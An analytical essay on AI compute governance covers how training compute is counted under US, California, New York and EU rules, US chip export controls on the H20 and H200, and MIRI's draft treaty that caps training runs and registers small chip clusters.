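The executive order covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations but did not specify what "trained" included. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether this covered fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. They describe a developer who, instead of training a bigger model from scratch, gives further general training to an existing model that is below the threshold. If the original run took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the additional training 5 × 10^25, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, but neither run exceeds the threshold by itself. Published estimates of training compute normally covered only the final pretraining run, a convention that would have helped this developer.

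California's law closes that gap by counting both the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Rollouts probably count, since reinforcement learning (RL) requires them, but a company could argue that only the updates modify the model. Using a model to generate synthetic pretraining data fits the wording less well, because this happens before the original run starts and doesn't modify any model.

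*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's SB 53 inspired New York's framework. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute used to make them cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that moved it closer to SB 53, so rollouts and synthetic data raise much the same questions under New York's law.

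The EU has the most detailed rule. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the head of the Act, extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission will apply the Act. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

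As a general rule, the European Commission wants companies to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a model writes 100 samples of private training data and the company keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines also list things a company may leave out:

- synthetic data that anyone can download
- evaluations and other tests that don't improve the model
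- research that helps only "through lessons learnt by humans", including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of a parent model that the company later distils
- the training of auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during RL

| Activity | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Unclear |
| RL updates | Count | Count | Unclear |
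| RL rollouts | Not named, but count under the general rule | Not named, but probably count | Unclear |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, with discarded samples | Not named | Unclear |
| Failed runs | Don't count if only people learn from them | Not named | Not named |
| Serving customers | Doesn't count | Not named | Doesn't count |

Rollouts fit the Commission's rule for synthetic data well, because they are private text that a model generates for its own training, and the company discards many of them. For ordinary models, which face lighter duties above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is much less clear whether discarded rollouts meet this narrower definition.

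The exclusion for research also leaves unclear how to count experiments run by AI agents. If a human engineer runs a thousand small experiments and finds a better training method, their compute is left out of the total. But if an AI agent runs the same experiments and then changes the training program without human involvement, the compute counts on a literal reading, because no human has learnt from the results. The Commission probably didn't consider this case when it wrote the exclusion in 2025. Companies now use agents in this way, so it matters which reading the Commission adopts.

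Deployment doesn't clearly separate training from inference either. The recital refers to the period "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats later versions from the same company as one model and asks companies to keep tracking compute after release. A round of RL on a model already in service therefore adds to its total. Answering customers adds nothing, unless the company later trains on the answers. The cluster of 100,000 H100s serving a model like DeepSeek-V3 at 280 million tokens a second does about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP of inference in a year. If the company trains its next model on the best 1% of those answers, the other 99% are "discarded data" on a literal reading. The compute for all the answers then counts, and the new model is at 65 times the EU's threshold before its own training begins. A more sensible reading would leave out the unused answers, since the company would have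 generated them for customers anyway. But that would give companies a reason to get their training data from the services they sell.

### One model under several counting rules

Suppose that a company builds a model with the following amounts of compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP:

- 6.0 for the final pretraining run
- 2.0 for private synthetic data used in that run
- 0.6 for RL updates
- 2.4 for RL rollouts, including discarded ones
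- 1.5 for an earlier pretraining run that the company abandoned
- 20 for serving customers in the first year

The total depends on the rule:

| Counting rule | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run only | 6.0 | Below |
| Pretraining and RL updates | 6.6 | Below |
| SB 53's list, with rollouts but no synthetic data | 9.0 | Below |
| The Commission's general rule | 11.0 | Above |
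| The same, with the abandoned run | 12.5 | Above |
| Everything, with a year of customers | 32.5 | Above |

The choice of what to count makes no difference to this model in the EU, because even the smallest total is six times the EU threshold of 10^25. If every amount were a tenth as large, whether the model crossed that threshold would also depend on the choice. The Commission's total excludes the abandoned run only if the company started again from scratch. If the company reused weights from that run, the computation used to train them counts.

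A narrow rule also gives the company a way to stay below the threshold. Suppose it wants another 2.0 of rollouts, which would take its total under SB 53 from 9.0 to 11.0. It could instead run an earlier model on the tasks, keep the good solutions and fine-tune the new model on them, as Reflection did in one stage of Beam's training. The fine-tuning itself takes little compute, and the company can argue that generating the solutions was only data preparation. The total under the Commission's rule is 13.0 either way. This broader rule is harder to avoid, but the company has to record what happened to each batch of text its models produced.

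Even careful companies could report different totals. The Commission accepts any estimation method that the company believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A company whose true total is 11.0 could report 8.5 and stay within that margin, since 8.5 × 1.3 is just over 11.

The choice of formula can cause a much larger error. Under the guidelines, a company can either multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation, or use 6 × parameters × training tokens. The second method works for pretraining but misses most of the computation in RL. If a model with 37 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens in rollouts and trains on 1 trillion of them, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the rollouts took another 7.4 × 10^23, so the formula counts less than a quarter of the total. A regulator who wants to count rollouts should ask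 for chip records as well.

Companies have to make these estimates early because EU law requires them to give notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects a forecast before the main pretraining run begins. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also recommend a broad count with specific exclusions. However, they warn that self-play, synthetic data and reasoning at the time of use have weakened the link between pretraining compute and what a model can do. Among companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared details of how it divided its compute, so much of the study's guidance was based on limited data and informal conversations with employees.

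### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for US legislation that would cover developers of models "requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP". The framework doesn't define training FLOP. A developer would be covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents.

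David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 FLOP threshold in October, when a bill he attributed to Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In a post partly reprinted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that rich laboratories could bear compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagreed, saying that most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

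Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer a large amount. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach it in 29 days, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The EU uses the same number and has the same difficulty. About 20 models had passed it by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens more within months. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up that rents 10,000 chips for a month stays outside the rules until it also meets the financial condition. If the bill in Congress keeps that condition, the objection about small companies would be much weaker. It would still apply to start-ups that grow quickly, which may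 be what Sacks meant by "eventually".

The two sides may be counting differently. Neither Sacks's figure, as EconoTimes gives it, nor McCandlish's comes with a counting rule, and the choice of rule can change the total a good deal. Beam's RL took at most 294,000 GPU-days, so adding it to the pretraining multiplies the chip time by up to 3.2. The increase in FLOP is probably smaller, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text. Even with the full factor of 3.2, a Claude model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining would total almost 3 × 10^26, well over California's threshold but far short of 10^27. For counting alone to explain a tenfold gap, RL and synthetic data would have to use nine times as much compute as pretraining, which a company might do, though no published run comes near it.

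More likely, Sacks meant the leading models, while McCandlish meant most of one company's models in a year, which would include small and cheap ones. Both can be right if Anthropic's largest model took several times 10^26 FLOP and the rest took less than 10^26. McCandlish's point also supports the lower number. If the figure includes RL, most of the year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and a federal law with the same threshold would not cover them either. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities could then make sense.

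### Proposals to count or declare inference

All these rules ignore the compute that a finished model uses to answer a request, even though more of it can make up for less training. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore recommend taking inference into account, using rough conversion rates between inference and training compute. They mean the extra compute a model uses on each task, beyond what is usual for its size. The total for all customers would measure the model's popularity, since answering more requests doesn't make a model more capable.

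One way to apply their idea is to adjust the training figure. If a company trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and sells it with enough additional inference to replace a hundredfold increase in training, a regulator could treat it as a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model. But the exchange rate between inference and training depends on the task. The same model might count as 2 × 10^26 FLOP for mathematics and 5 × 10^24 for writing, and the regulator would have to choose one figure. A customer can also change the amount of inference long after the company has filed its estimate. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says one advantage of training compute is that a company can estimate it in advance, and an adjusted figure would lose much of that advantage.

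*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi of the French institute Inria for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes leaving the threshold unchanged and adding three separate duties. Companies would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to a model, and support this with signed specifications and logs. They would test for dangerous capabilities at that maximum as well as at lower settings. In high-risk uses, they would also keep the model's full reasoning for auditors. All three duties could go into technical annexes to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, without a change to the Act.

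The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported results of OpenAI's o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. This is good evidence that a model below the threshold can compete with leading ones. It is weaker evidence that inference compute made up for the smaller training run, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek may have trained its model more efficiently, which a rule about reasoning budgets would not address.

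Testing at the maximum budget seems the most useful of the three duties, since evaluators who test at a low setting can miss what a customer will get at a high one. A limit on a single call is much less informative about agents, which may make hundreds of calls on one task, a problem noted in the poster. If a company truthfully declares a maximum of 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls of that size still uses 50 million. Declaring a maximum per task would be more informative, but a customer can split one task across several accounts.

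Caparelli Piochi concedes other gaps. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the logs could mislead an auditor. A small model distilled from a larger one can inherit abilities without using any more inference, and a budget declaration would not reveal this. A company that publishes a model's weights no longer controls the budget. The poster proposes that the company disclose the information in the documentation, but whoever downloads the model can still run it for as long as their chips allow.

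## Export rules that tried to separate training chips from inference chips

A limit on chips avoids most of this counting, because an official only has to read a specification sheet. The United States has run the longest test of such a limit, restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. From late 2023 to early 2025, its rules blocked the chips best suited to training but allowed one that was very good at inference. This distinction resulted from what the limits measured, not from an explicit exemption for inference chips.

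### What the rules measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export rules, feared that models trained on advanced chips could help China design weapons and surveillance systems. Its 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it met two main thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and the other, set at 600 gigabytes a second, for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. The speed of this exchange matters most in large training runs, because thousands of chips each work on part of the data and have to combine their results before every adjustment of the model.

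Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that kept the same arithmetic speed but had slower links between chips, running at 400 gigabytes a second. Engineers can partly make up for slow links by having chips exchange less data, and DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link test, around which Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's reason for the wider controls, which was that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule used two numbers:

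- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per number
- Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Multiplying by the number of bits gives a chip about the same score whether it performs 1,000 trillion operations on 16-bit numbers or 2,000 trillion on 8-bit ones. Performance density stops a buyer from getting round the limit with a larger number of small chips, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains. A data-centre chip came under control if it met any of these conditions, which Export Compliance Daily and Mondaq set out:

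- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92
- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 up to 5.92

These measures are sensible for pretraining, since the number of operations largely determines how long a run takes, but none of the conditions involves memory.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

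When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens already exist, so the chip fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens. Arithmetic then limits the speed, as it does in training. When the model writes its answer, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, which slowed the H100s in LMSYS's test. With a single user, the chip performs only two operations for each parameter it fetches, so the speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the processor.

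When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each fetch of the model's weights for all of them. However, it must separately read a record of each user's conversation so far, called the key-value cache. These records also take up memory, and they grow with the length of the text. A good chip for generating tokens therefore needs large, fast memory more than fast arithmetic.

### A chip just inside the limit

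Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, with ample memory but limited arithmetic performance. The figures below come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), and the TPP scores are calculated from them.

| | H100 | H20 |
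|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 148 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes a second, both directions) | 900 | 900 |
| TPP | About 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, below the 2,400 limit. The conditions that start at a TPP of 1,600 apply only to chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Because the bureau no longer considered link speed, Nvidia could give the chip the same link speed as the H100, more than twice that of the A800.

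The 32-billion-parameter model that Jaghouar and colleagues trained shows what this meant for customers. Its weights take up 62 gigabytes, so it fits on either chip. Suppose that one user sends a prompt of 2,000 tokens and gets an answer of 1,000. At peak speeds:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the prompt | 0.13 seconds | 0.86 seconds |
| Time to write each token | 18.5 milliseconds | 15.5 milliseconds |
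| Total time | 18.6 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Memory left for conversations | 18 gigabytes | 34 gigabytes |

The H20 processes the prompt much more slowly than the H100 but still finishes first. It also has almost twice as much memory available for other conversations. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported before the launch that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models, which is close to the H20's 19% advantage in memory bandwidth.

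The H20 loses its advantage when enough people share a chip. With more than about 43 users at once, the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck and the H100 generates text faster, if it has enough memory for all the conversations. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses about one parameter in 18 for each token, a group of chips would have to serve roughly 800 users at once to reach the same point. Such models and long conversations made the H20 more useful than its TPP suggests.

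The H20 was a poor chip for pretraining. Completing a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days at 40% utilisation would take about 670,000 H20s, compared with 100,000 H100s. The rule made such a run much more expensive, but still possible.

The US limit did much less to restrict RL, in which most of the chips may be generating rollouts. If a company divided its chips as Reflection did for Beam and used H20s for the rollouts, it would need faster chips for only 1,920 of about 10,500, or less than a fifth. It might need more H20s than that division implies, especially if the tasks included long documents, but the limit would still apply only to the 1,920 faster chips.

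### The licence requirement of 2025 and its reversal

Chinese companies were not keen on the H20 at first. Early in 2025 they reportedly began to order more of them to run DeepSeek's models, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia said in a filing that the requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. This closed the gap in the government's 2023 thresholds, which did not cover either measure. The government's official reason was still the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and the filing doesn't mention inference.

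Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to use (Nvidia, 2025). In July the administration signalled that it might allow sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025).

Twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that month to oppose the sales. They pointed out that recent gains in AI had come from reasoning models, which use a lot of inference, and that the H20 was very good at inference. The H20 can also generate the rollouts that RL uses to improve the next model, which strengthens their case.

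Those who favoured sales mostly made a different argument, about who would supply China in the long run. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that selling a later chip, the H200, under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). On this view, selling American chips to China keeps Chinese developers on American software and leaves Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers.

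Both arguments can be right, since one is about the computing power China gets now and the other is about the chips it will make later. The Chinese government seems to take the second seriously. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If so, sales might hurt Chinese chipmakers, but Beijing can prevent that by refusing the imports, so the United States can't count on making China dependent. Neither argument supports treating training chips and inference chips differently. Opponents of the sales thought inference chips were too valuable to sell, and supporters soon wanted to sell chips that could also train models.

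### The H200 and the end of the distinction

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory (141 gigabytes) and more memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes a second), according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. It is therefore as good as the H100 for pretraining and better for inference. Nvidia advertises up to twice the H100's speed when running language models.

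The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, falls below both limits. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay chips for American customers, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to American users. An independent laboratory had to test each shipment, and the buyer had to prevent unauthorised access to the chips. These conditions limited the chips' performance, their number and who could use them, but didn't restrict an ordinary commercial buyer to inference.

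By May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had applied to sell, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips. In one cluster at 40% utilisation, 75,000 H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 39 days.

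In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

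### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that this training may have taken place in data centres abroad.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The text no longer favours inference, and the bureau's stated aim is to control computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models.

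The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, counted across data centres that work as a single system, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach that total. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to do 10^26 FLOP of training, so the threshold is very low for a rule about frontier training runs. At the speed LMSYS measured with DeepSeek-V3, the same chips could hold about 42,000 conversations at once, so the threshold restricts a fairly modest chatbot service as well as a training cluster.

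The rule exempts one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that people see. A data centre needs no licence to run them because the bureau does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption again raises the difficulty of classifying work on general-purpose chips. ByteDance ranks videos and also develops language models, so a data centre that rents chips to it has to know which of the two the chips are used for, and it can't tell from their specifications.

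### Could today's inference chips support a better line?

The H20 was a training chip with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. Chipmakers now sell hardware designed for inference from the start, and a government might hope to let companies buy it without limit. Whether such a policy would still limit training depends on the chip's design.

Google's Ironwood, introduced in 2025 as a chip for the "age of inference", can also train models. It performs about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, more than twice as many as an H100, and has 192 gigabytes of memory. Google can link 9,216 of them into one system, and markets them for large-scale training and reinforcement learning as well as inference. In April 2026 it announced separate chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8i has more memory than the 8t and is better suited to generating tokens, but it is still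 a programmable chip with fast matrix arithmetic, so a company could train on it, though less efficiently than on the 8t.

Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in September 2025, is designed to process very long prompts. This work depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth, so Nvidia gave the chip high arithmetic throughput and cheaper, slower memory. Its TPP would be several times that of the H100, so a limit based on TPP would class a chip designed for inference as a training chip. That would be partly justified, because the chip's main weaknesses for training are its slower memory and links, which engineers can partly work around.

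Groq's chips come closest to a real division between training and inference hardware. They keep the model in a small, extremely fast memory on the processor and have no large external memory. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and announced its own version, the Groq 3, the following March, with about 500 megabytes of memory per chip. Holding DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per parameter takes about 1,340 of these chips, compared with 5 H200s.

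Training needs much more memory than inference, because the program also stores the error signal for each parameter and running averages of earlier updates. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 10.7 terabytes for this model. That would fit on 76 H200s but would need more than 21,000 Groq 3 chips, before counting the memory for the text being processed. Nobody with access to ordinary chips would train a large model on Groq 3 chips. However, some other chips that rely on on-chip memory can train large models. Cerebras, another American company, makes a wafer-sized processor that does this by streaming the parameters in from separate memory machines.

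| Chip | Training a large model | Generating rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Possible, at about a seventh of the H100's speed | Good |
| Ironwood | Good | Good |
| TPU 8i | Possible, but less efficient than on the TPU 8t | Good |
| Rubin CPX | Possible, with slow memory and links | Good for reading long tasks, weaker for writing |
| Groq 3 | Impractical | Very fast, but needs many chips |

All of these chips can help with rollouts. A company could do its RL updates elsewhere and load the new weights onto its Groq chips after each one, as Reflection did on its inference machines. Fast chips might even help RL more than they help customers, since the slowest rollouts often hold up the next update. These chips could also generate synthetic data and run research agents. Nvidia designed the Groq 3 to work beside its ordinary Rubin GPUs, so a data centre that follows this design would also contain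 chips that can train.

A stricter rule might try to keep chips from having the numerical precision that training needs. Google's original TPU, from 2015, worked with 8-bit integers and could only run models that other hardware had trained. But training methods now need less precision, and DeepSeek did much of V3's pretraining in an 8-bit format. Regulators could also restrict the links between chips after installation, which would regulate the data centre rather than the chip.

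Any rule about new chips would not change existing ones. Most of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in January 2026 can train models. If companies could buy unlimited inference chips, they could serve their customers on those and use the old chips for training.

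## A draft treaty that bans large training runs and monitors the remaining chips

A treaty could cover existing chips as well as new ones by requiring owners to register them and let inspectors see what the chips are running. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft of such a treaty. It was written by members of the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more capable AI until it can be made safe. The draft bans large training runs and restricts research into better training methods, but lets data centres keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues offer it as an example and concede that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like it.

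The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, defined as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the numerical limits.

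### A treaty that banned large models altogether

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had proposed a shorter treaty with the same upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. Governments would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above that limit. Anyone who developed or used a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments.

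This treaty had little need to separate training from inference, because an inspector who found a machine running a banned model would not have to ask whether the output was for a customer or for the next model's training data. But GPT-4 had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train and was already in wide use, so a literal reading would have forced OpenAI to switch it off. The MIRI draft applies the 10^24 FLOP limit only to new training. Existing services can continue, but inspectors again have to distinguish training from inference.

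### The limits on training

| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10^22 FLOP, within the bans below | Report in advance, written approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Banned |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training after pretraining, such as fine-tuning or RL. For a run that needs approval, the developer reports the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must agree in writing before the run starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. In an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency generally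 counted as approval. Under the current text, either government can stop a medium-sized run by withholding its signature.

The technical body's director can exempt activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, unless a council member vetoes the exemption. An exempt run may exceed 10^24 FLOP if it is supervised. For smaller runs, an exemption can mean that the developer should expect approval.

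The upper limit is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took more than three times as much compute, and the EU's threshold for extra duties is ten times as high. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

The draft only partly specifies what counts towards these limits. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't let a developer do more training, since the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters and names RL as an example, but it does not specify whether the inference used to generate rollouts during RL counts. Suppose a developer uses 10^23 FLOP to post-train a model like DeepSeek-V3, and the model generates ten tokens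 for each one it trains on. The developer can train on about 450 billion tokens if only the updates count, but only about 100 billion if the rollouts count too.

Generating synthetic data with an old model doesn't change any parameters, so the compute it uses seems to fall outside the treaty's limits. Inspectors would still see the data before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and could refuse to approve the run if they objected to how the developer made the data.

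### Why post-training has its own limit

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, but changing it substantially takes many chips, which inspectors can monitor. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

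A single limit of 10^24 FLOP would work badly for these models. If it applied to a model's total compute, a model already at 10^25 FLOP would be over the limit, and a hospital could not legally fine-tune it. If it applied to each new run, a developer could take the same model and add almost 10^24 FLOP of RL. The result would probably be far more capable than a model trained from scratch with that much compute.

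The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, leaves room for modest changes. It would rule out RL on the scale of Beam, whose updates, not counting rollouts, ran on up to 1,920 GPUs for four weeks. If those chips performed like H100s at 40% utilisation, the updates took up to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 20 times the limit.

However, the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would total nine times the limit. The inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but they would not learn of runs below 10^22 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos found a similar gap in the US executive order. Counting all the training a model has received since the agreement took effect would close the gap in the draft.

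### Which chips the inspectors watch

Each government would have to register every "covered chip cluster" in its territory and make sure it is in a declared facility. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power or more memory (1,280 gigabytes) than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a site, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. The draft measures computing power by TPP, as the US export rules do. The TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips is about 47 times as high.

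The original November 2025 text had no memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why the team added one in April 2026. An evader could divide a training run among many small groups of chips, each below the existing limit. The draft already banned this, but if an inspector found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. After reviewing published experiments and simulating bigger ones, MIRI estimated that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. The evader would also need five times as many groups of chips, and therefore more people who might report the project.

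The memory limit has a large effect on chips that are good at inference. Under a TPP limit alone, someone could keep 106 of Nvidia's H20s without registering them. The memory limit reduces that to 13. For the H200, it reduces the number from 16 to 9.

An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could still run a large model. DeepSeek-V3, at one byte per parameter, would fill about half of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes of memory. At the speed LMSYS measured on a larger system, the cluster could serve roughly 900 people at once.

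### Is 16 chips too low?

Some readers of the proposal object that nobody could train a frontier model on anything close to 16 chips. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in late 2025. They also have too little memory, since at 16 bytes per parameter they could train a model of at most 80 billion parameters. Even after a tenfold improvement in algorithms, 64 chips would need about 50 years to match such a run.

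MIRI instead compares the cluster with its own limits on training. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years. A two-year run would be unprecedented, and somebody might notice it. With 64 chips, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take six months.

The authors also want a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if the agreement took two years to come into force, a run of 10^24 FLOP could by then achieve what takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, so the authors prefer to risk setting the limits too low. They suggest that the chip limit might have to fall to 8.

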